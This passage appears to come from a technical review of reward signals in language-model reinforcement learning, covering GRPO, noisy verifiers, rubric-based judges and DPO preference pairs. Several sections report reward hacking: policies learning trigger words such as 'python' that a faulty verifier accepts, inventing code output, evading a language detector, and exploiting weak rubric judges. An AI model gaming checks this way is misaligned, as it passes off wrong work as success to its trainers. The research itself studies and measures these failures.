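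Sampling explains the failures. Suppose the policy meets both constraints in 1.2% of its responses. With 96 responses per prompt, as in the Qwen runs, about 69% of groups contain at least one success. If the success rate is only 0.01%, about 1% of groups contain one, and the policy can learn nothing from the rest. The theory with exact gradients leaves this out, because an exact gradient includes every response, however rare.

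So a policy trained with binary rewards on a hard pair of constraints has a real chance of learning nothing, while partial credit may at least teach it the easier constraint. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to binary rewards did better when the starting policy almost never succeeded. They tried several pairs of constraints and reported those that showed typical behavior, so their results do not show how often each outcome occurs.

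### What GRPO's division can repair

GRPO divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, so low variance is harmless if the only fault is that the scores are scaled down. In the Pythia experiment, the low-variance reward was the true reward multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. GRPO cancels this factor, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero, so it should learn about as well from this reward as from the true one. Razin and colleagues ran that comparison only with RLOO, which keeps the factor.

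*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size, which fits the extra weight it gives to very easy and very hard problems. But a larger step cannot help when the only response that stands out is too rare to appear in the group. If a response with a probability of 0.0001 scores 1 and all others score 0, only about one in 625 groups of 16 contains it. In every other group the scores are identical, so every advantage is zero after GRPO subtracts the mean. The same happens to a policy that has learned only the easy constraint under partial credit, since nearly all of its responses score 0.5. If one response in a group of 96 met both constraints, GRPO would give it an advantage of 9.7, but the policy has to generate that response first. The runs that stalled under partial credit used GRPO, so the division does not prevent stalling.

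Where the scores do differ a little, the division can amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the mean squared error of GRPO's estimated gradient on a prompt is at least proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K \cdot \mathrm{Var}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the level of noise on that prompt and $K$ is the number of sampled responses. If the variance falls to a hundredth and the noise stays the same, this minimum error becomes a hundred times larger. Multiplying all scores by 0.001 would shrink the noise along with the differences and do no damage. But if a reward model sees almost no difference between the likely responses, what remains may be mostly noise, and GRPO will treat it as a full-sized signal. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the error.

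Multiplying the rewards by a constant before RLOO training has a similar weakness. Razin and colleagues warn that it also enlarges the noise in the estimated gradient, and it did not change their results in preliminary tests.

Their GRPO experiments tested whether the best reward model depends on the policy. The table shows the gain in simulated true reward, averaged over three runs, for three starting policies of about 1 billion parameters each and four public reward models.

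| Starting policy and method | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, RLOO | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.108 | 0.148 |
| Pythia, GRPO | 0.101 | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.067 |
| Llama after supervised fine-tuning, RLOO | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.274 | 0.278 |
| Llama after supervised fine-tuning, GRPO | 0.274 | 0.290 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Llama Instruct, RLOO | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.124 |
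| Llama Instruct, GRPO | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.159 |

With RLOO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best reward model for the fine-tuned Llama model and the worst for Llama Instruct. With GRPO, the four reward models were about equally good for the fine-tuned Llama model, given the variation between runs. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was still the best for Pythia, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average for Llama Instruct, slightly ahead of GRM-Gemma-2-2B. The best reward model therefore still seems to depend on the policy with GRPO, but the evidence is weaker than for RLOO.

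The results also show that higher variance does not always lead to a higher true reward. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was the least accurate and never gave the best true reward. For Pythia, GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four and gave the largest gain with both methods.

These runs provide little evidence about whether GRPO's division removes the variance problem, because they sampled only two responses per prompt, and GRPO uses only the order of the scores in a group of two. If variance mattered in these runs, it must have been for a reason other than the size of the updates. A reward that varies more within prompts also tends to rise more, in its own units, for the same change in the policy, which may partly explain RM-Gemma-2B's large proxy gains. Shang and colleagues compared reward models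 using RLOO with four responses per prompt. They report similar results with GRPO but give no figures.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, tried to raise the reward variance within GRPO. Their method adjusts the scores in each group to maximize their variance. It keeps the mean unchanged and the scores within the allowed range, and it never reverses the order of two responses. The top scores move to the maximum and the bottom scores to the minimum, with at most one value in between. If the range is 0 to 1 and the four responses are equally likely, scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 1, 0.7, 0 and 0. The variance rises from 0.037 to 0.192, but the two worst responses are now tied.

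They report that training was significantly more efficient than with ordinary GRPO. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation as usual, the division cancels the increase in variance, so that increase can't explain the gain. The relative spacing of the advantages does change. In the example, they go from 1.43, 0.39, −0.65 and −1.17 to 1.31, 0.63, −0.97 and −0.97, so the second-best response gets a stronger push upward and the third a stronger push downward. Whether that helps depends on the responses. If the second-best response is a common, mediocre one, the stronger push could make a stall more likely.

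## The same faulty verifier in training and in selection

Developers can use the same verifier as the reward in training and later to choose among sampled answers. Hou measured how much harm the same fault does in each use. The verifier was a program that checks answers to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset against the known solutions. Hou made two faulty versions of it. One reversed each verdict with a fixed probability, so it accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones. The other checked only whether the response had the required layout.

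For selection, Hou drew 32 answers to each of 512 questions from OLMo-2-0425-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, and used each version of the verifier to pick one answer per question. For training, Hou ran GRPO on the same model for 80 steps with a version of the verifier as the reward, then used the undamaged program to grade the trained model's answers to 1,319 test questions. Before selection, 20.9% of the sampled answers were correct, and before training, the model scored 18.3% on the test. The table shows the accuracy in each case and, in brackets, the share of the exact verifier's gain that remained.

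| Verifier | Best-of-32 selection | GRPO training, by seed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 77.2% (100%) | 44.4% (100%) |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% (57%) | 42.1% (91%) and 45.9% (106%) |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% (14%) | No test result |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% (0%) | Not run |
| Layout only | 21.3% (1%) | 26.0% (30%) and 22.5% (16%) |

Flipping 10% of the verdicts removed 43% of the gain from selection and little or none of the gain from training. The 106% is not evidence that the noise helped, because Hou trained with the exact verifier only once and repeated runs differ by a few points. Hou also warns against comparing the accuracies across columns, because training and selection used different questions.

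A technical failure prevented a test-set evaluation at 30% flips, so Hou compared the runs after 60 steps on 1,024 questions held out from the training data. Accuracy started at 42.3% and rose to 51.7% with the exact verifier, 51.6% with 10% flips, and 48.1% and 50.1% in the two runs with 30% flips. Training kept 99% of its gain at 10% flips, and 61% and 83% in the two runs at 30%. These shares are less precise than those in the table. The starting accuracy matches Hou's figure for greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, whereas the test figures come from random sampling. Accuracy with greedy decoding started much higher and rose by only 9.4 points in total, so a one-point difference in accuracy changes the share by about 11 percentage points. Even so, both training shares at 30% flips are well above the 14% that selection kept at that rate.

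### Why selection loses more

With 10% flips, the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones ($t = 0.9$, $f = 0.1$), the same as in the earlier selection examples. On hard questions, most of the answers it accepts are wrong, and drawing more answers can't raise the success rate above the ceiling.

Training uses every verdict. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $\tilde r$ be the verdict after possible flipping, and let $e$ be the flip probability. Then

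$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = (1-e)\,r^* + e\,(1-r^*) = (1-2e)\,r^* + e.$$

With $e = 0.1$, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The added $e$ has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The factor $1-2e$ shrinks the average gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8, but correct answers still earn more on average. A single update may move the policy in the wrong direction, but over 80 steps of 256 responses the policy receives about 20,000 verdicts, and the errors largely cancel. Selection has only 32 verdicts per question, and its result depends on one accepted answer.

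The ceiling for selection therefore depends on the ratio $t/f$, while the average direction of training depends on the difference $t - f$. With 10% flips, this difference is 0.8 for questions of any difficulty.

Some of selection's loss also comes from Hou's choice of 32 draws. On a question that the policy solves 20% of the time, if 10% of the verifier's verdicts were flipped, selection would keep about 62% of its gain with 32 draws and 75% with four, assuming that the system picks at random when the verifier accepts nothing. Hou did not compare training and selection at the same KL divergence, so distance from the starting policy may also explain part of the difference.

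### Group normalization does not cancel the noise

Hou goes further and claims that GRPO removes the effect of the factor $1-2e$ "exactly", because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling of the rewards. That would be true if every reward in the group shrank by the same factor, but flips change individual rewards from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and only the averages shrink. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the flipped rewards, which might not shrink at all.

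Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the correct expression for large groups. After normalization, the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is

$$\frac{t-f}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},$$

where $s = tp + f(1-p)$ is again the share of answers that the verifier accepts. For $p = 0.2$ and no flips, the standard deviation is 0.40 and the gap is 2.5. With 10% flips, $s$ is 0.26, the standard deviation rises to 0.44, and the gap falls to 0.8/0.44, or about 1.82. The loss is larger on hard questions.

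| Share of correct answers | Gap without flips | Gap with 10% flips | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 73% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.6 | 26% |

Hou also relies on Adam's rescaling of the whole gradient. This could offset a loss of signal common to all questions, but it can't restore the balance between hard and medium ones. It may not even offset the common loss. GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 1 with or without flips. When sampling noise makes up most of the gradient, flips therefore weaken the useful part without making the whole gradient much smaller, so Adam's rescaling does little to compensate.

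Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether the arrangement of the flips matters. They trained the open model Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with unit tests. In one setting they flipped each response's result with a probability of 10%, and in another they flipped all the results in a group together with the same probability. Each response has the same expected reward in both settings. But flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it without changing the size, so on average 80% of the signal remains on every question, however hard. The best validation score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with individual flips. Individual flips kept about 91% of the gain, close to Hou's result, and whole-group flips kept 98%. The direction of the difference fits the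 formula, though only two runs used individual flips and the validation set had only 90 problems.

A weaker signal can slow training without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues prove this for a simplified model of GRPO without a KL penalty. If $t$ exceeds $f$, the policy eventually answers correctly every time, and noise only delays it. If $t$ equals $f$, the policy drifts, and if $f$ is larger, it gets worse. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, its performance went from improving to declining at this boundary. Hou's runs with 10% flips are consistent with this, since a modest delay would be hard to see with so few runs.

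With a KL penalty, noise can also lower the final success rate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that noise weakens the reward signal while the penalty keeps its full strength. For a question that the starting policy solves 20% of the time, the paper's formula with a penalty strength of $\beta = 1$ gives a final success rate of about 68% with clean rewards and 55% when 10% of rewards are flipped. At $\beta = 0.04$ both rates are practically 100%, so the loss may be negligible with a weak penalty.

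Real training runs vary more than these models predict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on competition mathematics when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the same experiment collapsed when 30% were flipped, although $t - f$ was still 0.4. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance for noise may partly reflect that choice.

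### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A policy can learn the pattern in the layout check's errors, whereas random flips have no pattern to learn. Hou's figures for the untrained model imply that the check accepted practically all correct answers and 93% of wrong ones. It was therefore only 1.08 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, which makes it almost useless for selection. In training, 97% of responses eventually had the right layout, so nearly all earned the full reward, but accuracy stayed far below the level reached with the exact verifier. Hou at first measured progress in these runs with the training reward itself, which gave an apparent accuracy of nearly 100%.

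In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random from systematic verifier errors. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the question or the response, for example on whether the response contains a particular word. They added errors of both kinds to an exact verifier and trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on decimal arithmetic, using a variant of GRPO. With the exact verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

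Moderate random noise delayed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. Systematic false rejections usually had the same effect, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive words that got past the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. But a policy can't work around a verifier that rejects all answers on some subject, because it gets no signal there.

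Systematic false acceptances did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain percentage of the correct one, almost all of the policy's answers were soon accepted, and it stopped improving. In other runs, the verifier accepted every response that contained a particular word. Accuracy plateaued at a mediocre level when the word was "Certainly" and fell almost to zero when it was "python".

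The effect of each word depends on what else the policy writes with it. A response that begins with "Certainly" can still contain correct arithmetic, but the policy learned to produce "python" by writing code it couldn't run and inventing the output. Egashira and colleagues measured this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger receive under the exact verifier. Common triggers tended to cause collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

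The verifier's initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor of the training results. In one comparison, the verifier accepted near misses either on both sides of the correct answer or on only one. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, probably because it trained the policy to guess consistently too high or too low. Using the exact verifier at every tenth step largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step.

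They planted these errors deliberately, and errors in real verifiers may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on real test suites that let some wrong programs pass with training on repaired suites. The amount of wrong code that earned a reward stayed flat during training, and the models improved in both cases. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaks raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. Each leak was specific to one task, so a mistake that passed one suite probably didn't help with the next problem. But a word that fools a language-model judge works on every question. In one study in the survey, a policy trained with such a judge ended up producing only the phrase "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

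### False acceptances and false rejections

For random errors, the formula for the normalized gap shows when each kind does more harm. A strict verifier with $t = 0.4$ and $f = 0.1$ and a lenient one with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.6$ have the same difference, $t - f = 0.3$.

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO gap, policy correct 20% of the time | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GRPO gap, policy correct 80% of the time | 0.63 | 0.82 |
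| Selection ceiling, policy correct 20% of the time | 50% | 27% |
| Selection ceiling, policy correct 80% of the time | 94% | 86% |

With many draws, the strict verifier is better for selection on both questions. For training, it is better on the hard question and worse on the easy one. Strictness had a small advantage in an experiment by Rad and colleagues with a difference of 0.3. A policy trained on rewards whose errors were mostly false rejections scored 16.0, and one trained on rewards whose errors were mostly false acceptances scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

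Comparisons of real verifiers suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye replaced their unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the judge with 4 billion parameters accepted more wrong ones than the judge with 30 billion. The policy trained with the smaller judge peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. The policy trained with the larger judge reached 0.871. However, there was only one run per judge, and the judges differed in other ways too. The researchers also varied the rates of false acceptances and false rejections separately, but that test can't show which error is more harmful, because swapping the two rates in their whole-group design leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged.

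*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model judge with a check based on Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The Lean check accepted 88% of correct answers, against 96% for the judge, but 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, against 75.9% for the judge. All three models tested had a higher average score when trained with the Lean check. But that training also used a fallback reward for cases where the proof failed. When this was replaced with a reward of zero, the Lean check beat the judge for only one of the three models, so the fallback reward may account for much of the advantage.

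False rejections also lower performance. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, correcting a rule-based mathematics checker's false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Avoiding false acceptances should come first mainly because some are systematic, and a policy can learn to produce more of those.

### Cheap verifiers and weak verifiers

For the many tasks that have no answer key, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model judge which criteria a response meets. Two studies of this method seem to disagree about how good the judge must be.

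Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. They compared up to 12 judges and had three frontier models score the resulting policies. With Gemma 4 26B, an open model, as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter policies came within 1 point of the best on average, and grading cost about 99% less than with the frontier models. Using the least expensive judge with at least 80% accuracy cost even less and came within 3 points on average, but on one set of medical questions it lost 6 points and captured less than half of the possible gain. The researchers chose these judges after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

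A judge's agreement with the frontier models only roughly predicted training results. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B made the policy worse than it was before.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical questions, the weak judge wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its verdicts and wrongly denied one in 6.8%. The strong judge's rates were 4.8% and 3.2%.

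Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the policy had newly earned credit for. With the weak judge, the share of these that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Often the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

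Much of the disagreement disappears once the judges' price and quality are considered separately. The strong judge in the second study is an open model that was also one of the 12 candidates in the first. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, was the cheapest judge in the first study's price comparison. In the second study, it agreed with the reference models on 90% of medical verdicts, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini. Both studies also found that some judges can harm training.

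The difference in training length is harder to reconcile. The runs with cheap judges lasted about 100 steps, whereas the decline with GPT-4o-mini began after step 200. Steps may differ in size between the two studies, but the shorter runs could easily have ended before a similar decline began. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues did not specifically test whether models exploited the judges, and did not repeat runs with controlled seeds. Their accuracy threshold of 80% might not have excluded GPT-4o-mini, which had 83% agreement on the other study's medical questions. Their study supports using a well-chosen cheap judge for a short run, but it doesn't show that the same judge would be safe in a longer one.

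A better judge also can't correct a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier, while judges without it preferred the untrained model. The trained policy's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate and less concise. The scores in the cheap-verifier study come from frontier models applying rubrics, so they could miss the same kind of decline.

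## Direct preference methods need correct labels on informative pairs

In policy-gradient training, a judge or verifier scores new responses at every step, so later scores can outweigh an early mistake. DPO in its original form learns from a fixed set of pairs, usually with one label each. A wrong label stays wrong for the whole run, and a response that appears in no pair gets no label. The results therefore depend on which responses the developer pairs as well as on the labels.

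### The policy as its own reward model

DPO's loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with $\beta$ times the log of the probability ratio in place of the reward. This quantity is the policy's implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that every policy is the KL-penalized optimum of its own implicit reward. An error in the implicit reward is therefore an error in the policy, with no separate optimization step in between.

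With a typical $\beta$ of 0.1, even large changes in probability give small implicit rewards. If training doubles one response's probability and halves another's, the rewards are +0.07 and −0.07, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first a 53% chance of winning. For a 90% chance, the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's must grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. If both responses are 200 tokens long, training only has to make each token of the first about 6% more likely and each token of the second about 5% less likely.

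The pairs can also be created during training. In online or iterative DPO, a reward model labels new samples from the policy as the policy changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the DPO loss's ability to use responses from any model as an advantage, but cautions that lowering the loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward.

### Labels or score gaps

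When a reward model labels the pairs, ordinary DPO keeps the winner and discards the scores. Other methods use a different loss for the same implicit reward gap, $h = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$:

- DPO uses $-\log\sigma(h)$, which keeps falling as $h$ grows.
- IPO (identity preference optimization) uses $(h-1)^2$, in the form given by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. It aims for a gap of 1 on every pair.
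- Regression on score differences, the idea behind REBEL and reward distillation, uses $\big(h - (r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))\big)^2$. It aims for the gap in the proxy's own scores.

Like DPO, IPO ignores the sizes of the scores, because its regression target is the same for every pair. Only the third loss needs calibrated score gaps. For the earlier prompt with four responses, suppose proxy A equals the true reward, B exaggerates the lead of the best response, and C divides every score by 100. The table gives the expected true reward under each loss if a tabular policy trains to the end on all six pairs with $\beta = 1$.

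| Loss | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| IPO | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Regression on score differences | 2.08 | 2.31 | 1.01 |

Regression reproduces the KL-penalized optimum for each proxy, so it learns almost nothing from C. IPO cannot give all six pairs a gap of 1, because responses 1 and 3 would then be 2 apart. Its loss is lowest when neighboring responses are 0.5 apart. DPO's loss never reaches a minimum, and in the limit its policy gives the best response every time. The three policies end up at different distances from the starting policy, so the table doesn't show which loss is best.

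DPO's result also depends on every label being right. If C swapped the two best responses, fully trained DPO would always return the second-best one, even though their scores differ by only 0.01. Such a small gap would hardly affect regression. The size of a gap is therefore useful if a small gap means that the reward model is unsure, and harmful if it only reflects the units. A developer who doesn't trust the gaps enough to train on them can still use them to decide which pairs to keep.

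### Choosing the pairs

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical way to build preference pairs. A judge model scores several candidate responses to each prompt from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. For helpfulness data, the developers kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the bottom score. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't learn to prefer a certain length.

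The lowest-scoring response is not always the best one to reject. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 200 responses per prompt from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, taking more samples did not steadily improve results, and results worsened for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then marked seven positions in each prompt's score distribution, from the minimum to the maximum, and trained each model on all 21 possible pairs.

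The best pairs usually had a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one two standard deviations below it. With these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction following. That was about 3 percentage points higher than with the usual extremes. Pairs that were too close did much worse, with a win rate of 34.6% when the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean.

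Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of possible overfitting. Perhaps the worst of 200 responses has some obvious defect, so the policy learns little about ordinary mistakes by telling it apart from a good answer. Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random ones as the rejected response. With 400 samples, this gave 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the extremes. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but with normally distributed scores it would average only 1.2 standard deviations below. Avoiding the very worst response seems to matter more than choosing one at an exact distance below the mean.

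The chosen response matters more than the rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt five responses of different quality, as scored by a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was the worst of the five, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was the best, changing the rejected response from the worst to the second best lowered the win rate only to 33.6%. Rejecting the worst response worked best here, but it was the worst of five rather than of 200, so the result is consistent with the recommendation by Xiao and colleagues.

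A formula by Pan and colleagues helps to explain this. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and suppose that the developer draws from them independently. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting policy, this equals $\pi_w$, and the policy learns to imitate the chosen responses. Something close to this happened in an experiment where the chosen responses stayed fixed and the rejected ones came from the policy during training. The model's win rate was 37.6%, compared with 35.8% after plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

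At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gains a factor of 1,024 relative to one equally common in both. The formula amplifies accidental differences, such as length, in the same way as differences in quality, so a developer has good reason to filter by length.

Two sets of pairs can have equally correct labels and still differ in how well they train a model. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on coding problems. Every chosen answer was a verified solution from GPT-4o, and every rejected answer failed at least one unit test. Rejected answers usually come from the model being trained, but failures from smaller models worked better at every size and took less computation to generate. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing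 its own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%.

Cai and colleagues attribute this to how much the two answers in a pair have in common. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a wrong answer that returns the smallest differs from the right one in the essential step. An answer that returns the largest number but never less than zero is nearly right, so DPO can learn only from the mistaken zero. A model's own failures after fine-tuning are often near misses like this, and the starting policy gives them a high probability. Among failures from the same source, matched on length and tests passed, the less probable ones still trained better models, by up to 1.3 points. But the rejected answers had to resemble code, because random text added little to fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone.

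It isn't clear how far this applies outside code and mathematics. On general prompts, Pan and colleagues found that mixing in 10% of the policy's own responses raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good. Their baseline used pairs written by other models, many perhaps as strong as the policy, and they didn't test failures from much smaller models.

### Wrong labels

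DPO multiplies each pair's update by $\sigma(-h)$, the probability of the opposite label under the implicit reward. If the policy has correctly learned an implicit reward gap of 2.2 between two responses, a correct label has a weight of 0.1 and a flipped one has a weight of 0.9, nine times as much. If 10% of the labels for such a pair are wrong, the updates from correct and flipped labels cancel out and the gap stops growing.

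*ROPO* (2024) gives the general result. If the better response would win with probability $P$ and each label flips with probability $\eta$, the probability that DPO learns is

$$P_\eta = P + (1 - 2P)\,\eta.$$

With $P = 0.9$ and 20% flips, the probability that a label favors the better response is 0.74, and the implicit reward gap falls from 2.2 to 1.05. The better response keeps the higher implicit reward as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a gap of 1.05 still multiplies the better response's odds by about 35,000, so random flips would hardly change the final policy if every pair had many labels. With one label per pair, the errors can cancel only across similar pairs, and a flexible model may memorize the errors instead.

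In experiments, additional wrong labels do much more harm when many labels are already wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) compared several direct preference methods and found that DPO and its variant SimPO were the most sensitive to flipped labels.

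Methods that correct for label noise can recover some of the loss. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with such a correction performed about as well as one trained with plain DPO when the labels were clean, and won 72.3% and 69.5% of comparisons on two datasets when 30% of the labels were flipped. Corrections can also make results worse when the labels are clean. On one of these datasets, ROPO's method won 69.3% of comparisons against plain DPO with 30% of the labels flipped, but only 25.9% with clean labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise found that plain DPO did better without noise and its own correction did better as noise increased. A developer therefore needs some idea of the error rate before choosing a method.

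None of these noise studies gave DPO and policy-gradient training the same errors, so they don't establish that DPO tolerates noise less well. Hou's GRPO runs lost little or nothing when 10% of verdicts were flipped, but those flips were new at each step, whereas a flipped preference label is permanent. Pan and colleagues do cite earlier experiments in which DPO was more sensitive to data quality than PPO.

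If RLHF uses the same fixed comparisons, its reward model learns from the same wrong labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that, under linear models, RLHF and DPO with noisy labels both reduce to estimating the parameters of a logistic regression. This suggests that any difference between the methods comes from what each does after learning from the labels. The evidence for policy-gradient training is also disputed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some earlier results looked good mainly because the supposedly wrong data contained correct answers.

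### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Correct labels don't prevent overoptimization. In the 2024 study that compared DPO with IPO, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three direct preference losses and seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, the win rate rose and then fell, as in RLHF with a separate reward model. With a weak KL penalty, the best results came after a quarter of one pass through the data. The decline was less common with IPO, probably because its loss stops rewarding a larger gap once the gap reaches the target, and less common in the largest model than in the smallest.

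This is partly because the DPO loss compares only the responses in the pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses that start out equally likely, and the data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The loss is lowest whenever these two responses are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives each the same tiny probability and almost always produces the third response, which nobody has rated.

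DPO can raise the probability of an unrated response, although Pan and colleagues say it leaves that probability unchanged. In a tabular policy, the response's logit stays fixed, but its probability rises if the rated responses lose probability overall. In a small simulated environment with a single labeled pair, Rafailov and colleagues observed both responses become less likely while sequences outside the data gained substantial probability. A separate reward model can also be wrong about unrated responses, but the policy then moves toward them only if they get high scores. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) proposes a loss that limits the effect of the rejected response and guarantees a minimum probability for the chosen one.

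In the summarization runs, the probability of the chosen response fell while the win rate was still improving, so a fall isn't always a bad sign. The win rate declined only after the probability had fallen further. Within each model size, the win rate also had no clear relationship with how accurately the implicit reward ranked test pairs, so the researchers couldn't use that accuracy to find the best checkpoint. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports that label noise slightly raised the pair accuracy of one DPO variant while its outputs got worse.

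### Why implicit rewards misjudge reworded answers

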